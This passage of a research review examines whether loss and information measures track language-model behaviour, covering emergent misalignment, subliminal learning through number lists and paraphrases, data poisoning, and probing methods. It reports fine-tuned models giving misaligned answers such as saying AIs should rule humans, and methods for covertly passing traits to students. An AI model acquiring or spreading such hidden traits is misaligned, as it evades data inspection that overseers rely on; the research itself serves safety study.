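| Wanda | Deletes | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Perplexity ranks the six versions correctly for classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. For numerical questions, it misplaces only GPTQ. GPTQ and AWQ differ in loss by only 0.02 nats per token, but GPTQ's score drops by three times as many points as AWQ's.

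GPTQ uses sample text to decide how to adjust the weights, and here the sample came from the same collection as the perplexity test. That might have improved its perplexity without improving its arithmetic. These models also reached their losses by having weights rounded or deleted after training. Trained models with equal loss might behave alike because training builds up their abilities in a similar order, but there is no reason to expect rounding or deleting weights to remove abilities in the reverse order.

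Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, looked at which words are responsible for the difference in perplexity between paired sentences. For example, "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself" differ only in the key word, which makes one of them ungrammatical. If a model was relying on that word, they expected it to account for nearly all of the difference. It accounted for at most about half in two grammar tasks. In a task about ambiguous sentences, the key words accounted for much more, and sometimes all of it. A model's accuracy on a task was unrelated to the share that the key words accounted for.

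Prins and colleagues conclude that the models use cues other than the expected ones. This may be right, but a share below 100% is not in itself a sign of bad reasoning. A language model predicts each token from those before it, so a surprising word should also change the probabilities of whatever follows. They did not compare models with equal loss, but their method would be a good way to do so, since it could show whether two such models assign low probability to the same words.

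### What survives, and how to test it

Lourie, Cho and colleagues state that capability depends on loss alone once the training data are fixed. The mixture-of-experts result contradicts this, and so does the work on weight decay if capability includes what a model can learn from fine-tuning. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that models of similar kinds, trained in the usual ways on the same data, get similar average scores when they have equal loss on new text. Loss is therefore a sensible first test when choosing between designs, as long as somebody also checks the design with the lowest loss on the tasks that matter.

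Even equal scores wouldn't show that two models behave alike. Two models that each get 70 out of 100 questions right may have as few as 40 of those in common. Mayilvahanan and colleagues don't establish whether their models get the same questions right. The benchmarks also don't measure dispositions, such as which requests a model refuses.

To find out, researchers could train several kinds of model on the same data, including mixtures of experts and models with a wide range of weight decay, and save checkpoints with equal loss on new text. They would then compare the models' answers to each question on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and again after identical fine-tuning. They would need several runs of each design with different random starting weights, because even two runs of the same design will disagree on some questions. If models of different designs disagreed no more often than runs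 of the same design, equal loss would mean similar behaviour, at least on those questions.

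## Can data with little visible information change behaviour?

Fine-tuning experiments show that a small amount of information can change a model's behaviour a lot, and that data can change a behaviour without containing anything recognisable about it. The number of bits in the data therefore doesn't track behaviour closely, at least when researchers count the bits without reference to the model that trains on the data.

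### How many bits it takes to reach a score

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model gets nearly all its knowledge and skills from pretraining. Post-training, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, then mostly teaches it which style to answer in. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made this idea measurable. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on it:

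C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score(P) ≥ δ }

The program has to handle new inputs and may make some mistakes, unlike in Kolmogorov complexity. If it can use a model with weights θ, the shortest length becomes C(T_δ | θ). A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be enormous, but one that can call a good model might need only a few worked examples. The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, a short program is enough if it can call a pretrained model.

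Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and others contained adapter weights. They used the same model to compress the prompts and examples, and didn't count standard software libraries towards the length.

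On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models started with accuracies between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, most of them Python code, raised the accuracy of the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, by more than 40 points to 72.2%. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of one photograph, raised it to 78.4%, about 6 points higher than the smaller program did.

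The contrast between pretrained and post-trained models was even larger. Post-trained models were close to their best scores with about 10⁴ bits, while the pretrained 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 kept improving on GSM8K up to about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes). Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining has made possible.

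The larger figure is only an upper bound, and probably a very loose one. It is about the size of 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, which suggests that the best program contained a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. A program could instead include the fine-tuning data, which take up only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, and repeat the training, so the true complexity is probably more than a thousand times smaller. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the gains stopped at 5 × 10⁶ bits. The researchers acknowledge that the post-trained models had already trained on GSM8K's practice problems.

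The direction of the result is still believable, and it fits the work on excess description length, where a few bits were enough to elicit a skill the model already had. The number of bits needed depends mostly on how close the model already was to the behaviour, and much less on how large the visible change in behaviour is.

### Narrow data with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as recommending that AIs should rule over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. They named this effect emergent misalignment. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that later work found it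 in several model families and sizes.

The amount of data did matter, since repeating 500 of the examples for the same number of training steps had a smaller effect. But the broad misalignment disappeared when the requests explained that the flawed code was for a computer security class, even though this left the code the same and barely changed the number of bits. Researchers have also found that poisoning training data with a small, roughly fixed number of documents can implant a behaviour in models of several sizes.

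A person who read Betley's examples could at least see that something was wrong with them. In subliminal learning, there is nothing to see.

### Preferences in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give a "teacher" model a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers.
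3. Fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the system prompt, on about 10,000 of these lists.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students in the original experiment chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment, even after the experimenters removed numbers with bad associations.

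Cloud and colleagues found that language models couldn't name the animal by reading the lists. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a simple classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The teacher was a Qwen model, and Qwen models were the most susceptible to subliminal learning of the three kinds tested.

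The whole dataset can still hold a lot of information when the classifier scores only 0.53, because the classifier had to judge one list at a time, while a student trains on thousands. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, one toss gives almost no evidence that it is biased, but 100,000 tosses leave little doubt.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that very simple statistics in training data can be enough to change a model's behaviour. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then filled new lists with independent random draws at those frequencies. In small Pythia models, these lists produced 40–92% of the effect of the real ones. In OLMo models they produced only 5–36%, and in earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. An ordinary frequency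 count would therefore pick up much of the signal in Pythia, but a reader could not tell from the count that the signal had to do with dogs.

### Why copying numbers can change a preference

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows the idea. Suppose a small increase in a raises the model's score for the number 087 by the same amount and its score for "owl" by twice as much. A small increase in b raises the score for "owl" by the same amount and doesn't affect the score for 087.

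Training the teacher to prefer owls moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the score for "owl", say a by 0.2 and b by 0.1. The teacher's score for "owl" rises by 0.5 and its score for 087 rises by 0.2. A student with the same starting weights is then trained only to match the teacher's score for 087. This training raises a by 0.2, which raises the student's score for "owl" by 0.4, although the student never trained on anything about owls.

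More generally, let Δ be the teacher's small change in weights, and let J be the matrix of effects that the weights have on the outputs the student copies. The teacher's outputs shift by JΔ. A step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction unless that change left the copied outputs exactly the same. This argument doesn't depend on what the copied outputs contain. In a student with different starting weights, however, raising the score for 087 might leave the score for "owl" unchanged or lower it.

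Cloud and colleagues showed this with a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network, described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), has some extra outputs that serve no purpose. A student trained only on images of random noise, and only to copy the teacher's extra outputs, still gained some ability to recognise digits.

The theorem covers much less than the experiments. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes a single step from the shared starting weights and guarantees nothing about later steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher that has moved further from those weights gives a clearer signal at first, but that the student may then recover a smaller share of the change. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, while the owl-loving teacher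 has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt.

### Whether teacher and student must start alike

In early experiments, number lists rarely passed a preference from one model to a different one, which seemed to confirm that the models had to share starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia and OLMo models that shared their starting weights, their pretraining data, both or neither. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal was stronger than every control student's, and the median rise in preference among those students.

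| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia, share of students | Pythia, median rise (points) | OLMo, share of students | OLMo, median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

(All the Pythia models trained on the same text, so for them "pretraining data" means its order.)

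Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary. They helped considerably in Pythia, as the theorem would suggest, but did not help in OLMo. In both families, the effect was by far the strongest when teacher and student were the same model. Between different Pythia models, the strongest effects often appeared only after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text in general.

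### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Number lists have almost no meaning, so Gisler and colleagues tested whether the signal also survives in ordinary text. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. A teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences about other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second language model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95. Teachers that favoured dolphins or eagles also paraphrased insults about those animals. The table shows how much more often these teachers' students named the animal than did students of a teacher with no assigned favourite.

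| Animal | Unrelated sentences (points) | Insults about the animal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

The effect was strong for only two of the five animals. For those two, whether the text insulted the animal made no obvious difference. Insults paraphrased by the neutral teacher didn't significantly raise the preference for dolphins, so mentioning dolphins often doesn't explain the effect.

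A faithful paraphrase has the same content as the original by Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, so the preference would have to be in the choice of wording. The main doubt is whether the paraphrases were faithful, since people did not rate them systematically. But another language model rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases, and the researchers found few insults that the teacher had softened.

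### What carries the preference

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the link between animals and numbers is an accident of the model's weights. If a model that favours cats instead wrote more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, the lists would have a meaning that somebody clever enough might decipher.

To test whether accidental connections can carry a preference, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken any connection the model learned from text about cats and create new accidental ones. Preferences passed from teacher to student 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama as they did without the noise. This is good evidence that accidental connections can carry a preference.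 Hadley and Gultepe concede that it doesn't prove such connections carry preferences in an unmodified model, and they tried only one way of adding noise.

The change in the student does have a meaning, however. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), preferences spread in clusters, so a student could also become fonder of traits related to the teacher's. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers, then used the students to interpret text prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the student's favourite animal more often than it did with the original model.

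Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that fits both findings. A steering vector is a fixed set of values added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. They propose that the system prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, which makes it favour cats and also happens to shift its choice of numbers. In their account, the student learns a similar vector because it helps to predict those numbers, and this vector makes the student favour cats too.

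They supported this by intervening on the teacher's activations. Removing the vector while keeping the prompt stopped the teacher's lists from passing on the preference, and adding the vector without the prompt made the lists pass it on. The account may not hold for every model. Hadley and Gultepe trained steering vectors directly on lists from prompted teachers, and these vectors didn't reliably pass on the preference.

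### Whether it is an artefact of LoRA

Most of these experiments trained adapters with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter's rank sets how many independent directions each layer can change in. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. In a Qwen model, the effect was weak at low ranks, peaked at a rank that depended on the animal, and faded at higher ranks. It disappeared when they trained all the weights.

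The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student of a teacher that favoured wolves, trained with a rank-32 adapter and Qwen's usual system prompt, named the wolf 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%. In tests with other animals, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect.

Blank and colleagues also saw no effect from full fine-tuning, in three models. With LoRA, the loss on the lists didn't determine whether students acquired the preference. Students trained by plain stochastic gradient descent reached about the same loss as those trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, but only the Adam students acquired the preference.

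But Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, at a much higher learning rate. "Artefact" is therefore too strong if it means that the effect requires LoRA. Nief and colleagues have better support for calling it fragile. Their results are a problem for any measure of the data, because the LoRA rank and the system prompt can determine whether the same kind of lists changes a student's preference.

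### Measuring the information relative to the student

One could still argue that information measures track behaviour, because the lists only look uninformative to people and simple classifiers. The student assigns its own probability to each number, and measured with those probabilities, the lists may contain a lot of information about the teacher's prompt.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, provide a way to test this. Suppose the student keeps its original weights but receives some system prompt s. Its expected loss on lists from a teacher with prompt s* is

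loss(s) = entropy of the teacher's lists + KL(teacher with s* ‖ student with s)

The KL term is 0 when s is the teacher's prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. With enough lists, one can therefore identify the teacher's prompt exactly from the student's probabilities.

Hu and colleagues searched for prompts that lowered the loss on lists from a Qwen teacher. Their method, SALVE, first finds a set of activations that works well in place of a prompt, then asks the model to put them into words and keeps the wordings with the lowest loss. The table compares SALVE's results with those of two other search methods, averaged over four animals.

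| System prompt | Loss on the lists | Answers naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 4% |
| Found by GBDA (gibberish) | 0.452 | 9% |
| Found by LARGO | 0.449 | 38% |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 88% |
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% |

The reply is right about the amount of evidence. If the losses are in nats per token, as is usual, the teacher's prompt saves 0.16 bits per token. At 30 tokens per list, 10,000 lists would contain about 49,000 bits of evidence for that prompt over no prompt. Picking one animal out of 1,000 takes only 10 bits.

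But even these bits don't track the preference well. GBDA's gibberish achieved more than half of the possible reduction in loss but hardly changed the model's favourite animal. LARGO's prompts had nearly the same loss and a much larger effect on the preference. Much of the evidence in the lists must be about other things that the teacher's prompt changes, such as how the teacher formats or repeats numbers.

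The information can also be present without changing the student. Two Llama models barely responded to fine-tuning on their teachers' lists, yet SALVE used those same lists to recover prompts that named the animal. The Llama students acquired the preference too when Hu and colleagues kept the lists the same but either added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt or trained only the weights that convert tokens into activations.

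When the student and the training method are fixed, the amount of information does matter. As Hu and colleagues replaced more of the lists with unbiased ones, the preference faded, and SALVE stopped naming the animal at about the same point. Tang and colleagues found that, among checkpoints of the same Pythia model, the strength of the effect was roughly a teacher factor multiplied by a student factor, with a correction for how close the two checkpoints were in training. This formula explained 90–97% of the variation in cases not used to fit it. If it held more widely, a measure on the data could at least rank datasets by how strongly they would affect any given student.

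The reply therefore preserves the idea that behaviour depends on information, but it implies that a measure computed from the data alone can't show which students the data will change. A file of numbers has the same entropy and compressed size whether it is used to train a student that will come to prefer owls or one that won't respond. Blank and colleagues found that certain steering vectors helped Qwen to predict its own teachers' lists, but the corresponding vectors in OLMo made predictions of Qwen's lists worse. Usable information allows for differences between kinds of learner, but if the class of predictors were all networks of a certain design, it still wouldn't distinguish between two of them with different starting weights, which can respond very differently.

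A measure that accounted for the student's exact weights would avoid this, but a developer would have to recompute it for every new model. It still wouldn't show which way the behaviour would change, since files from an owl-loving teacher and an eagle-loving teacher could each contain 49,000 bits. SALVE can show this because it produces a description instead of a number, but it was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector. In about a third of those runs, it found a prompt that named the animal but rejected it because a more generic prompt fitted the data better.

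## Does a model use the information found in its activations?

In subliminal learning, lists of numbers can contain plenty of information about a teacher's preference without changing the student that trains on them. Similarly, a trained network's activations may contain information about whether a word is a noun even if nothing later in the network depends on that information. To connect activations with behaviour, researchers have to show that the information is there and that changing it would change the output.

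### How a probe works

Training a part-of-speech probe takes a set of sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on. A researcher runs the sentences through a language model, whose weights stay fixed, and records one layer's activations for each word. The probe then learns to predict the labels from those activations alone. A linear probe predicts

p(label | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

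where h is the list of activations, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and training adjusts only W and b. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

High accuracy shows that the activations for nouns and verbs differ in a way that this kind of probe can detect. "Blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". The probe isn't given the rest of the sentence, so if it labels both uses correctly, the activations must contain information about the context.

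A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison, though. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a probe that estimated a chess player's rating from the activations of a model trained on records of games. A probe on an untrained network with random weights was off by only 215 rating points on average, because the players' ratings lay in a narrow range.

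*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) treats a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between activations and labels. By the data processing inequality, the activations can't contain more information about the labels than the sentence does. They can't contain less either, because two different sentences almost never produce the same activations. The same argument applies to an untrained network, so a perfect probe would give the trained and untrained networks the same score, which couldn't be used to measure what training had achieved.

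Real probes can miss information that activations contain. In English, the part-of-speech labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT, a Google language model, left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, against 0.39 for a probe on fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. In Turkish, however, BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText only 0.23. BERT's activations should contain everything that can be learned from the word itself, but the probe didn't extract it all, even though Pimentel and colleagues used deep networks as probes and kept the best of 50 attempts.

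In practice, a probe measures accessibility, or how easily a certain kind of probe can extract a property from a limited number of examples. This is the usable information described earlier, with the probes as the class of predictors. Accessibility matters because the network's later layers are also limited in how they can extract information. But the property may have been just as accessible in the input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) therefore counts a world model as learned only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result. This rules out more than one might expect, because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of geography.

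### Control tasks and code lengths

A powerful probe might also learn the labels by itself, using the activations only to identify each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. "Cat", for example, might always get tag 12. The tags follow no pattern in the language, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

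Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on ELMo, an older language model. They measured selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on tags assigned to words at random. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. The first probe's high score on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo than it seems, because that probe learned random tags almost as well.

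Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. Selectivity scores may also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Voita and Titov, introduced description-length probing, which doesn't require choosing the right size of probe because a complicated probe lengthens the code for the labels. The table gives the paper's results for the same two tasks, obtained with a probe with two hidden layers and a variational code. Without compression, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

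| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits as the real ones. In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but the real ones have the shorter code. Code length separates the two tasks better than accuracy does. A prequential code gave similar results. When Voita and Titov varied the design of the probe, code lengths changed less than accuracies.

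The two remedies can still rank layers differently. Layer 2 has higher selectivity than layer 1 (7.9 points against 5.6), but layer 1 has the shorter code for the real tags. Neither result shows which layer's information the model relies on, because both methods examine the activations and labels but not the model's output.

### Properties that a network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally many pairs with mixed tenses.

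They then probed both for tense, using other sentences. In one type of network, the probe scored 82.8% when tense had been useless in the network's training and 82.9% when it had varied. Guessing would score 50%. The results for whether the subject was singular or plural were similar, at 78.8% and 79.5%. The probe can't have reached these scores by memorising words, because its test sentences used different verbs and nouns from its training sentences.

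Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the same type of network started with random vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In artificial tasks, networks also encoded properties that appeared only as random noise. So a network can encode a property it doesn't need for the current task, either because the property was in the input or because earlier training made it easy to read. These networks were small, but there is no obvious reason why larger ones would encode less unneeded information.

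### Removing a property

A more direct test is to remove a property and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property from the final layer's activations.
2. Delete the directions that the probe relies on, so that its scores no longer vary from word to word.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe clearly beats always giving the most common answer.
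4. Pass the altered activations on to the part of BERT that predicts words, and measure its accuracy.

The control deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and it got 94% of them right before any directions were deleted. The table lists the properties in order of probe accuracy.

| Property | Most common answer | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
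|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

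A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but removing them did not hurt BERT's predictions, so a probe's accuracy is not enough to show that a model uses the information it finds. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, removing phrase boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, so whether BERT uses them also depends on the task.

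They conclude more generally that probe accuracy doesn't predict damage, and the figures in the table give a rank correlation of −0.09 between the two. But they tested only six properties and used raw accuracy, which isn't comparable between properties because a probe that always gives the most common answer scores 86% on named entities and 11% on grammatical relations. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats that baseline, the correlation with damage becomes 0.77. Ranking the properties by damage also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions deleted, which ranges from 22 to 738, so the damage may largely reflect how much of the activations the procedure destroyed. The phrase boundaries show that accuracy can mislead, but the overall relationship between accuracy and use is still an open question.

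### Collateral damage and backup routes

Deleting 738 directions from activations of only 768 numbers leaves little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the removals and found that for two of them, deleting random directions did even more harm than deleting the property. In those two cases, the original method gives no evidence that BERT uses the property.

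The paper also tests two gentler methods. For each class, mean projection deletes the direction from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE is similar but provably removes everything a linear probe could read. Removing grammatical relations with mean projection took 41 deletions, compared with 779 for the original method, and left word accuracy at 79.5% instead of 8.7%. Deleting 41 random directions left accuracy at 94.0%. LEACE left it at 86.8%. BERT therefore does seem to use grammatical relations, but most of the damage from the original method came from removing other information along with them.

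The ranking of the properties by damage also changed. Removing grammatical relations did the most damage under the original method, whereas removing detailed parts of speech did the most under both new ones. Removing the 12-class version of parts of speech mostly hurt function words such as "the" and "and". With mean projection, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners but didn't fall on verbs.

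Even a precise method also removes information correlated with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence, which is partly related to its grammatical role. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the correct labels after the removal and retraining the last step. Accuracy returned to above 92% for every property except grammatical relations, which reached only 74%. However, the removal may have taken other information even where accuracy fully recovers, because a full recovery shows only that the labels can make up for the loss.

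Removal tests can also miss information that a network does use. If the activations hold a second copy of the information, the output may stay the same after the first is deleted, as with the redundant information in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test. Linear removal methods also leave behind information that can only be read nonlinearly, which a later layer may be able to use. The title of *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026) suggests training a new probe after the deletion as a simple check. If the new probe can still read the property, the network may be able to as well, so unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the network makes no use of the property.

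### Editing the board in a game-playing model

A drop in performance after interfering with a property in the activations is weak evidence that the model uses that property, because many kinds of interference can make a model worse. Changing the property's value and correctly predicting the model's new output is more convincing. Board games are good for this test because their rules determine what the new output should be.

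In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data listed only the squares played, such as C4 and E3, not the board or the rules. Yet the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well.

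A probe with one hidden layer classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, against about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then edited the board by adjusting the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They ran the next layer, adjusted its activations too, and continued through the last layer. If the model was using the board, its predictions should have switched to the moves legal on the edited board.

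After the edit, the model's predictions closely matched the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the original predictions had an average of 2.68 errors when compared with the edited board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The edit reduced that average to 0.12. On boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, which can't have appeared in training, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a drop in accuracy would be, because random interference would hardly ever produce the right set of new moves.

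The experiment also shows a backup route. In one example that Li and colleagues plotted, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back, because it could still use the unedited activations from earlier moves. The change lasted only after repeated edits. If they had edited only one layer, they might have concluded that the model didn't use its representation of the board.

The choice of labels matters as much as the choice of probe. Li and colleagues concluded that this model represented the board nonlinearly because linear probes had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. This raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75.0% to 99.6% without any change to the network. A black disc alternates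 between "mine" and "yours" each turn, and a linear probe can't combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is. Somebody who used only the black and white labels would have badly underestimated how accessible the board was.

With the better labels, editing became much simpler. Adding a fixed list of numbers to each layer's activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Later work suggests that these results aren't limited to one model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on the game learned the layout of the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on chess models also work for "mine" and "yours" but not for white and black.

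The board doesn't fully explain the Othello model's moves. From about the middle of the game, the model often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the first one where a probe could read the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also uses a shortcut when few squares are empty. Yet editing the board in these late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors on average. So a successful edit shows that a model can use a property, but doesn't rule out other ways of reaching its answer.

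### Information that never reaches the answer

The activations of larger models contain a lot of information that the output doesn't. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (*What do your logits know?*, 2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Linear probes could read almost everything about the scene from the activations with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of objects that the question hadn't mentioned. An ideal information bottleneck for this question would have discarded these details.

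The researchers also probed the logits, which are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. The logits for "yes" and "no" mostly contained information that affects the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. With more of the top logits, a probe could also read the sphere's material and size, which nobody had asked about. This is a privacy risk because many companies let users see the top 20 or so logits. It also means that information can reach the output scores without clearly affecting the answer.

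The model may use some of this extra information to answer a later question. For example, a model that has just answered "yes" might next have to describe the whole picture. Information can therefore be called "unused" only with respect to a given output.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for alternatives that a model considers but doesn't write down. They trained a network, without labels, to compress groups of activations into a small set of codes, then calculated the mutual information between the codes. They chose this method over probes because probes bring abilities of their own. In tasks with several right answers, such as finding a path, the models' activations kept information about correct continuations other than the one they produced. Because the compression discards information, they use the numbers only to compare results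 within the same experiment. The method also measures only what information is available, so it can't show whether a model with two paths in its activations weighs them against each other.

A probe can also easily seem to detect an unchosen path when it is using other information. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, points out that a probe that recognises the chosen path can identify the other by elimination. After Sion ruled this out by changing only which of the two unchosen paths continued, the probe scored 52.1%, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. This shows how much a good control can lower a probe's score, though a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent.

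### Simple features look more important

Measuring activations can also lead us to underrate information that a network does use. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute several features of their inputs, some simple and some complicated. The features mattered about equally to the networks' outputs, but those that were simpler, more common in the data or learned earlier took up a much larger share of the activations.

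When the researchers taught a network the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. In *Representation biases* (2025), they offer a partial explanation. The natural ways to represent a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation, while a nonlinear feature can have several representations that aren't. The activations that represent a nonlinear feature may therefore look less consistent, even though the network computes the feature just as reliably.

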